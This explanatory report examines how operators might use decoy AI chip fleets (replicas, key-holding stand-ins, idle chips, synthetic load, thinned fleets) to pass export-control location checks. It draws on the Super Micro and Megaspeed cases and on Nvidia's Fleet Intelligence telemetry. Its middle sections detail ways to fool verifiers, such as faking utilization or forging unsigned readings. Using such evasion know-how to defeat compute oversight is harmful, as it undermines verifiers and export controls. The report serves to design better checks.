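# Detecting decoy AI chip fleets by checking utilization, power, cooling and billing against each other

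## What a location check proves and what a decoy fleet is

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic AI models use, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. A large model needs far more computing than one accelerator can supply, so companies install thousands of them in data centers, commonly eight to a server.

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced accelerators, chiefly to keep them out of China, on the argument that Chinese developers have money and engineers but are short of computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors the restrictions, quotes a former US official, Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. That gap makes smuggled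 chips valuable. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page that argues for tracking exported chips, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled into China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Both sets of figures come from campaigners, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that smuggling happens, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Lawmakers worry in particular about intermediaries, such as a company in Southeast Asia that buys chips lawfully and then passes them on.

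To catch that, a verifier (a chipmaker, a regulator or perhaps one day a treaty body) has to check after the sale whether the chips are still where they should be. The verifier needs a chip registry to check against. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that a registry might hold a unique identifier for each chip, such as a serial number, together with the buyer's name and the site or country of deployment. The operator, the company or state that runs the site, then has to show that the registered chips are there.

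### How a delay-based location check works

GPS is accurate to a few meters under good conditions, but the chip would be reporting its own position, and IAPS notes that anyone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. Satellite signals may also fail to reach the inside of a data center. Locating a chip by nearby cell towers or wifi routers has similar security problems and typically needs an extra antenna. IAPS therefore favors timing-based methods.

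A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a private key that belongs to it alone, and sends the result back. The server stops the clock and tests the signature against the chip's public key, which the registry has to hold as well. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. And since nothing travels faster than light, the elapsed time puts a ceiling on the distance:

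d ≤ c·t/2

Here d is the distance between the server and whatever signed the reply, t is the round-trip time, and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back.

Suppose the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. Then d is at most 300,000 × 0.002 / 2 = 300 km. If the nearest restricted country is 1,000 km from the server, the key that signed the reply is not in that country. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Forwarding the challenge to a chip abroad doesn't help, because the extra distance adds time.

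The 300 km ceiling for a chip that answers in 2 milliseconds is loose. Light in optical fiber covers only about 200,000 km per second, and network equipment slows traffic further, so the chip is probably much closer. Using a more realistic speed gives a tighter limit, but one that a determined operator could get around. At an assumed 100,000 km per second, the same reply would put the chip within 100 km. IAPS points to dark fiber, private cable free of the usual congestion and detours, over which a chip 200 km away could also answer in 2 milliseconds. The ceiling computed with c would still hold in that case.

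Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie inside every circle. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the spread of servers, while CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles. That is often enough to tell one country from another, though less so near a border, but not to tell one building from the next. The method is attractive because it is cheap. Software alone could do it, and IAPS estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

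Passing the check proves only that something holding the chip's private key replied from within a certain radius at that moment. It doesn't prove that the key was attached to a whole, working accelerator. Even if it was, the chip may have done nothing else all week, since signing a number takes a moment and an idle chip can do it as well as a busy one. The reply also doesn't show whose work the chip does. Supporters consider some of this a virtue. CAIS Action Fund reassures chip owners that the proposed law "verifies where chips are, not what they compute".

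### The Chip Security Act

The proposed law, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 and was close to passing in early December 2026, but had not passed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had told him in technical discussions that it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

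The Act's supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the Senate's managers were set to add it to their version along with two other China-related chip bills (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the package needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and the text of the combined package was due within days.

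The final wording could still differ, but a detailed version dates from June 28, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the House's defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary of Commerce names. Commerce could accept any of these:

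- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic written assurances, from a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- a delay-based location check of the kind described above
- some other mechanism that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

So even a location check is optional. An earlier version, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) posted in August 2025, required a mechanism "that permits location verification". Under the June text, Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It may also keep a registry of each chip's location and current end-user. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record was also optional in the version a House committee passed in March, because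 such records could later help verify a treaty.

The June text of the Act obliges Commerce only to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Commerce may also verify a chip's location and ownership, but it doesn't have to. The text doesn't require reporting of utilization, electricity use, workloads or revenue, but its phrase "some other mechanism" is broad enough to cover a power meter, if Commerce wanted one. It also orders a study of enhanced mechanisms, which must cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips as well as diversion. The study is due two years after enactment, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to act on it, so Rehman estimates that better mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Anything sooner would have to come from the industry. Nvidia, for example,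 will require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

The June text addresses deception in one place. It allows Commerce's final rule to require companies to report chips that a mechanism fails to confirm, including cases with evidence of spoofing. The March version required the rule to include that duty.

### Five kinds of decoy

An operator who faces only checks like these can satisfy them with a decoy fleet. A decoy fleet consists of registered accelerators, or stand-ins for them, kept so that a site looks as declared while the real computing capacity is absent or unused. Decoys differ in cost and in which checks they get past.

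The cheapest decoy is a replica, a board or a whole server that looks right but does not work. It holds no key, so it fails a location check. It can fool an inspector who only looks at the hardware, and on-site inventories are one of the routes that the June text allows. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were replicas. A replica costs little more than its metal and plastic, and it frees a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Advance notice makes this much easier. Rehman complains that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which gives an operator time to move incriminating objects off the site. The operator could also use that time to move replicas in.

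A stand-in is a device that answers with a real chip's identity while the chip itself is elsewhere. The operator gains the most from this type of decoy because the registry stays complete, every location check passes, and the real chip can work full time in a restricted country. Its success depends on whether the operator can extract the key from the chip and whether the verifier can test that a full accelerator is answering.

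A decoy fleet can also consist of genuine chips that sit idle. Accelerators are expensive and lose value every month, but there are still reasons to leave them unused. An intermediary who plans to send chips onward may want them to pass checks at the approved site until inspectors have visited or a buyer is ready. The chips stop responding to checks once they leave, but the June text allows a company "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before it must report a failure, and the chips can be moved during that time. An operator seeking permission to import more chips can also point to a hall full of installed accelerators as evidence of demand. A state might also hold chips in reserve, to switch on if it decides to break an agreement.

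Real chips running synthetic load serve the same purposes and are harder to detect. Synthetic load is computation, or plain electrical load, run only to give the appearance of work. The chips are warm, their counters show activity, and they pass location checks because they are on the site. The extra cost is mostly electricity and is small next to the value of the hardware, as the figures below show.

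The last kind is a thinned fleet, in which the operator removes some of the chips and reports the rest as the whole fleet. The operator only has to falsify the total, and can still show visitors a real business on the site, with real customers and staff. But missing chips cannot respond to a challenge. If 40% of the fleet is gone and the verifier challenges ten chips chosen at random from the registry, the chance that all ten are present is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A thinned fleet therefore works only if the verifier accepts totals or written assurances, lets the operator pick the sample, or accepts too many claims that chips are under repair. Otherwise, the operator has to replace the missing chips with stand-ins.

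Remote access is one serious evasion that involves no decoy. A Chinese customer can connect over the internet to a genuine accelerator at its approved site and use it for real work. Rules that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 deal with remote access, as does one of the other bills in the defense package.

### An invented fleet, and which checks contradict which decoys

Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 accelerators at one site, but 4,000 of them are gone. At the prices implied by the smuggling estimate for 2024, the missing chips are worth between $140 million and $200 million. The operator declares an occupancy of 70%, meaning that jobs or customers take up 70% of the registered fleet's hours. A busy chip draws 600 watts and an idle one draws 80 watts. The rest of the server draws another 300 watts per chip, whether the chip is busy or idle. The site's power usage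 effectiveness (PUE) is 1.25, which means the whole site uses 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment. Most of the extra 0.25 watts goes to cooling. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe an actual site.

The declared occupancy of 70% means that 7,000 chips are in use on average, but only 6,000 are there. Even if all 6,000 ran constantly, the declared figure would be 1,000 chips too high. A location check would miss this if stand-ins responded in place of the 4,000 missing chips.

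The cost of synthetic load follows from the same numbers. Taking a chip from idle to busy adds 520 watts, or 650 watts after accounting for PUE, which uses 15.6 kilowatt-hours a day. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.56 a day, or about $570 a year, for a chip worth at least $36,000. The electricity bill won't deter anyone who is willing to leave such a chip without real work.

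Five kinds of evidence could supplement location. Utilization is the share of time a chip is working, according to its own counters. Power is the site's electricity use, and heat is what the cooling system carries away. A workload check tests whether the jobs the operator reports really ran on these chips, and a revenue check compares the hardware with the hours that customers paid for. In the table, "yes" means that an accurate reading would contradict a declaration of 70% occupancy, assuming the whole fleet is the type of decoy in that row. The thinned-fleet row assumes that 6,000 chips remain.

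| Decoy | Utilization | Power | Heat | Workloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Yes, there are no counters to read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-in | Only if the device can't forge readings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real chip, idle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real chip, synthetic load | No | Not in total, perhaps in its pattern over time | No | Yes | Yes, unless the customers are shams |
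| Thinned fleet | Only if every registered chip must report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for synthetic load is the difficult one because physical measurements do little to distinguish real work from a chip running only to look busy. Power and temperature readings are the hardest evidence for an operator to falsify, at least if the verifier owns the instruments. The evidence that contradicts a synthetic load is in the job and payment records, which the operator writes.

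The row for idle chips makes them look easier to detect than they are. Idle chips contradict the declaration only when the operator claims they are busy, and an operator that declares 70% occupancy for 10,000 chips has already declared that 3,000 are idle at any moment. With all 10,000 on site, it could set aside the same 3,000 as stock for onward shipment, keep the other 7,000 fully at work, and match the declared total in every column. Only readings from individual chips would show that the same 3,000 were always idle.

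## Known cases: dummy servers and inventories that did not match

The decoys discovered so far are much cruder than genuine chips kept idle on a working site. In the best-documented case, involving the American server maker Super Micro, they were replicas that could not compute. Most of the other evidence is counts that don't match.

### The Super Micro indictment

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer". The main official account is a Department of Justice press statement summarizing the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.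 Its claims are allegations, except for what Sun has since admitted.

According to the statement, Liaw and Chang directed executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers often went from the United States through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents showing Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

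Super Micro's compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some of the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for Super Micro's August 2025 audit, about three months after the $510 million worth of real servers had left.

Some of the same replicas were in a warehouse again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Beforehand, Sun and another broker unboxed them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on the boxes and replicas, and repacked everything in Super Micro boxes. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it worked.

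The care they took with the stickers suggests that they expected inspectors to count the boxes, look at the contents, and check the serial numbers against a list. Nothing in the department's account suggests that anyone switched a server on. DIGITIMES reports that one defendant also allegedly coordinated with a "friendly" auditor to avoid scrutiny of the data centers where the servers were supposed to be.

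The evidence prosecutors have described comes from people's conduct rather than the hardware. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker working on the replicas. The defendants, brokers and Company-1's executives also exchanged encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team. The press statement doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious.

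Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, in a deal with prosecutors. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board, while Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's plea adds an admission to the prosecutors' accusations, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

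### What would have contradicted the warehouse

Measurements of power, heat, workloads and revenue are of little use for checking a claim that servers are in storage, because a stored server, like a replica, draws no electricity, gives off no heat, runs no jobs and earns nothing. A location check can't verify the claim either, because an unplugged chip can't send a response.

In August 2025, an inspector could have found out whether the servers were real by choosing a few at random and plugging them in. Using the invented fleet's figures, an idle eight-chip server draws about 3 kilowatts, so a warehouse with an ordinary industrial supply could test several at a time. A replica would have failed at once. Each chip in a working server could then have signed a challenge with its key, which is stronger evidence than a sticker that the hardware matches the registry.

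The storage story could also have been challenged much earlier, because a buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers presumably means to run them somewhere. Company-1 is based in Bangkok, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies it as OBON. He estimates that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Super Micro could have asked Company-1 for proof of a lease or a grid connection of that size while the orders were coming in. Company-1 might have answered that it planned to build a data center, or to install the servers in another country, but an auditor could have checked either answer.

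Revenue is a less certain test here. If Company-1 was supposed to be renting out computing, servers delivered in 2024 should have had paying customers by mid-2025. But Chinese buyers were presumably paying for the diverted hardware, and some of that money may have passed through Company-1's accounts. An auditor might therefore have found plenty of income, and would have had to check whether it paid for computing time or for the servers themselves.

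### A site without enough electricity

The Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people on August 24, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. Prosecutors say the defendants knew about the power problem before the sale and hid it.

According to Focus Taiwan, the sellers required a buyer to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and the intended use, and promise not to resell. For an order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site. Prosecutors say that two people from Flying Tiger Technology, a company on the whitelist, set out in February 2025 to resell servers for profit, found a buyer and planned the export for July. Chief Telecom, apparently the declared host, had neither the electricity nor the network bandwidth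 for the 130 servers ordered. The defendants allegedly knew this, concealed it and had the order submitted to Nvidia for approval.

If each server held eight chips, 130 of them would draw about 1.2 megawatts at full load, using the invented fleet's figures. Someone could compare a load that small with a host's electricity contract in an afternoon. A power check could therefore have revealed a mismatch with the order before anything shipped, and the rules already required technicians to visit the site. If the prosecutors are right, the weakness was that people involved in the sale controlled what Nvidia learned about the site. A utility or a landlord with no stake in the order would have been a better source.

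### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, is about how many chips it bought and how many anyone has seen. Nobody has reported dummy servers there.

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. It rents chips remotely to clients including the Chinese company Alibaba, which Grunewald notes is generally legal. In December 2025, Bloomberg compared Malaysian and Indonesian customs data with what it could learn about Megaspeed's data centers. According to Thairath Online's summary, *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, from 2023 through November 2025, and that its data centers did not seem to match that number. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal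 transfers to China, and Megaspeed denies any.

Accounts of the gap differ. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes a paperwork gap instead. Citing Bloomberg's reporting, she writes that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low.

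Both could be true if Nvidia's list had only about 86,000 chips on it. Its staff could have found every chip on the list and still been 50,000 short of the customs data. That would explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. This is a guess, but an incomplete list is a real risk because Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. An operator wouldn't need a decoy to hide the absence of a chip that the verifier had never listed.

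Nvidia's account has changed several times since. In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses and that these held the missing hardware, but it gave no number. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one". These statements are evidence that Megaspeed had many chips in the region. But without the count from each visit, outsiders cannot add up the total or rule out that staff counted some chips twice at different sites.

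According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told Washington that it had visited sites run by eight data center operators, but two of the eight denied having any Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg. There could be an innocent explanation, since the tenant in Malaysia was an affiliate called Speedmatrix and an operator might not have thought of the servers as Megaspeed's.

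### The boxes

Some of Megaspeed's chips were not running. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office released a letter citing a report that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was boxed and awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Huang couldn't recall when he had learned of that decision.

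It is unclear when the halt took effect. At the same hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its list of blocked customers in June 2025, and Nvidia says the ban has held since then, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Yet Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, also cites a report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after blocking it.

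As with the Super Micro warehouse, meters cannot distinguish a sealed box of accelerators from a sealed box of scrap. The refusal to open some of the boxes was therefore more informative than any meter reading could have been, although it proves nothing by itself. A verifier can limit how long it accepts the explanation that chips are still boxed. At the average import price of about $34,000 per chip, 50,000 chips cost roughly $1.7 billion, so a rental company has a strong incentive to put them to use quickly.

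Crypto News Navigator, reporting Bloomberg's findings second-hand, adds that most of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, had arrived more than six months before the December report, and that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwell chips, so the figure of a few thousand does not fit a total of 86,000 unless it comes from an earlier visit.

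If the early arrivals were installed by the summer of 2025, investigators could have checked Megaspeed's story against both power and revenue from then on. Using the invented fleet's power figures, 50,000 installed chips would draw about 24 megawatts if all were idle and 56 megawatts if all were busy. Megaspeed rented space from data center operators, who would normally know how much electricity a tenant uses and have no obvious reason to misreport it. Rental records could have shown whether customers were using close to 136,000 chips. Workload checks would have revealed little more about the missing 50,000 unless Megaspeed claimed that particular jobs had run on them.

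Megaspeed's finances raised questions even earlier. According to Thairath Online, it held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and did not explain how it paid for its purchases. Alibaba reportedly lent it money, which may partly explain how. A large loan is a reason to ask who really controls the chips, but it isn't evidence of where they are.

Some evidence has now appeared in China. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a rack of GB300 chips that a company called Shuoyao had pledged as security for a loan. The rack was at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, a former managing director of Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, which says it shipped the server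 to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

One rack holds far fewer than 50,000 chips, and finding it doesn't prove that Megaspeed sent it. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang told a House hearing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Still, the rack came to light through a loan, not through any check on chips in Malaysia.

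### The investigations of November 2026

Several announcements in mid-November 2026 are easy to run together, but they concern different companies.

According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed and Speedmatrix re-exported any of the AI chips they had imported. The ministry denied having cleared either company and said that its visits to the data centers were routine monitoring. Companies don't need a permit to import AI chips into Malaysia, but since July 2025 they have needed one to re-export high-performance US chips. Investigators can therefore start with the number of chips Megaspeed declared on arrival, subtract the lawful exports, and look for the rest, though a smuggler is unlikely to have applied for a permit.

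Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, and its home affairs ministry said on October 31 that the investigation was still under way. The charges over 917 servers are from a separate, older case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi Bingzhe, the director of a Singapore firm, faces 41 charges of consenting to fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. He is the fifth person charged in that case. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes him as a key officer of two companies and doesn't name Megaspeed as either of them.

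The older case began with charges in February 2025, and prosecutors added four companies in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reports that the suspects allegedly lied about who would end up using servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. If the buyers had claimed to run the servers in Singapore, electricity or customer records there could have contradicted that claim after the declared start date. Before that date, only the buyers' paperwork could have been challenged.

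Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, reports that the law firm will also count all of Megaspeed's chips. This inventory audit could resolve much of the dispute if the law firm published serial numbers, sites and dates and checked them against customs and sales records. But Megaspeed is paying for the audit, and a count in late 2026 can't show by itself where the chips were in 2025.

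### No public case of a decoy that answered a location check

As of early December 2026, no public case involves powered decoys that answered an electronic location check. The Super Micro replicas could not have answered one, and the questions about Megaspeed concern chips that were in boxes or that Nvidia had trouble finding.

The closest example is a claim, mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. Nvidia called reports of such schemes "far-fetched" in December 2025, according to Gizmodo. If the claim is true, the chips were genuine and might well have passed a location check on the day of the audit. Electricity records from the following weeks would have shown the site's load disappear, unless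 the operator replaced it with another load.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that operators can't build such decoys, because until recently they had little reason to try. In the Super Micro case, a hair dryer and some stickers had seemed enough to get through the inspections. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced only in November 2026 that it would require location verification from cloud companies outside the United States, and that it gave no start date.

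## Utilization readings from the chips, and why honest chips sit idle

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Nvidia will require, estimates where a chip is and collects telemetry, meaning readings that chips and servers report about themselves, such as utilization, power and temperature. Utilization is the obvious reading to check for a missing or unused fleet, but the headline figure measures less than its name suggests, and it reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls. Many honest operators would also show low figures.

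### What the counters measure

People usually quote "GPU utilization" for Nvidia's accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's documentation page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time during which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a program that runs on the chip. Each reading covers between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

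Under this definition, utilization measures how much of the time a kernel is running, regardless of how much of the chip it uses. The usual server version of the H100 has 132 processing blocks that can work in parallel. If a kernel keeps one of them adding 1 to a number forever and leaves the other 131 idle, utilization reads 100% because a kernel is always running, even though less than 1% of the blocks are in use. Readings can also be misleadingly high without any intent to deceive. Chips that train a model together spend part of their time waiting for each other's results, and a small communication kernel may keep running while they wait.

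Most of the other standard readings also come from NVML, a software library that lets programs query Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, write that polling NVML doesn't measurably slow a chip's work, so a verifier could collect these readings continuously. A second Nvidia tool, DCGM, adds more detailed readings, including the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply large tables of numbers. The last column below gives the expected readings for the endless loop on a single block, inferred from what each counter measures rather than from an experiment.

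| Reading | What it measures | Expected from the one-block loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time any kernel is running | 100% |
| Memory utilization | Share of time any program reads or writes the chip's main memory | Near zero |
| Memory used | Memory that programs have reserved | Low, unless the program reserves more than it needs |
| Tensor-core activity | Work done by the main arithmetic circuits | Zero |
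| Power | Watts drawn by the chip | Above idle, far below full load |
| Temperature | Heat at the chip | A little above idle |
| Clock speeds | Pace of the processing blocks and the memory | Possibly as high as under full load |
| Link traffic | Data moving between the chip and the server or other chips | Near zero |

Comparing several readings from one chip therefore exposes the simplest fakes. In the invented fleet, a busy chip draws 600 watts, so a chip that reports 100% utilization and 120 watts needs an explanation. But the operator can remove the contradiction by running heavy arithmetic on the chip. That raises utilization, tensor-core activity, power and temperature together, and it costs the $1.56 a day in electricity worked out earlier.

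### From the chip to the verifier

Nvidia's *Architecture*, part of the Fleet Intelligence documentation, describes how a reading passes from the GPU through the driver (the software the operating system uses to control the chip), then NVML and DCGM, to the Fleet Intelligence agent, a small program running on the server. The agent uses less than 1% of the processor's time, according to Nvidia's description of it (2026). It stores its data in a database on the same server and exports them over the internet.

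Everything between the chip and Nvidia's cloud service runs on the operator's machine. Following Nvidia's instructions, the operator installs the agent as "root", the account with full administrator rights. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends, but a dishonest customer can learn from it exactly what Nvidia's service expects to receive.

Evidence about the chip's identity takes much the same route but is better protected because it relies on attestation, in which a chip cryptographically signs a statement about itself. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's announcement of the service's general release, a remote service then compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or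 on demand. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the driver forwarding a request to the GPU and getting signed measurements back. The operator's software can block the measurements, but it can't change them without breaking the signature.

The attestation result doesn't appear to cover what the chip is doing. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the result. The current version has 31 detailed entries, including the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled, and whether the reply contains the random number sent with the request. No entry mentions utilization, power or temperature.

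| Step | Who controls it | Utilization, power, temperature | Identity and firmware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia, through the chip's design | No signature documented | The chip signs it |
| Driver, NVML and DCGM | Operator | Open to alteration | Alteration breaks the signature |
| Agent and local database | Operator | Open to alteration | Alteration breaks the signature |
| Nvidia's cloud service | Nvidia | Nvidia displays what arrives | Nvidia checks it against reference values |

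Utilization readings appear to be unsigned. Nvidia's documentation doesn't state this outright, so it is an inference from the list of claims and from the architecture diagrams, which show no signing step for telemetry. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a guide to the service, puts the integrity check under one dashboard tab and the graphs of utilization, temperature and power under another, which is consistent with this inference. A green mark for integrity means that the chip proved its identity and firmware, but it isn't evidence that the utilization graph is accurate.

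Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer even the signed identity for older chips. It supports attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on Hopper, which includes the H100. The limit seems to be in the service rather than the hardware, since Nvidia's list of claims includes a check for whether the chip is a Hopper or the older Ampere. An operator with 10,000 registered H100s could therefore enroll in Fleet Intelligence without any of the chips having to sign anything for the service.

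The operator also supplies the site label. When the operator enrolls a server, the agent passes along a "compute zone", which is meant to group machines by location. Nvidia has a separate delay-based estimate of location, which PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says is about as accurate as looking up an internet address.

### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia announced the service in 2025 as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It has since tightened the terms. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced the requirement for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting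 out AI chips) outside the United States.

Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

The announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the "identity and location" of their products for Commerce Department audits, and doesn't mention utilization. The agent does collect utilization data, so Nvidia could look for fleets that never do any work, but it hasn't said that it will. Nvidia would also need to decide how long the data must be kept. According to its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change the period. An operator that shortened it to a few weeks could make a long idle period hard to reconstruct.

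Getting companies to install the software may be easy. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American hardware supplier with a hub in Malaysia. He said that if promising to use the tool helps to get exports approved, "we're going to do it". A company planning to divert chips would have the same reason to sign up, and more reason to do so quickly.

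### What genuine readings could reveal

If a verifier could trust the readings, the next question would be how much they reveal about the work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari tested this for a different deception, in which a developer secretly trains a model (adjusts its internal numbers using data) and disguises the training as inference (running a finished model) or as work unrelated to AI.

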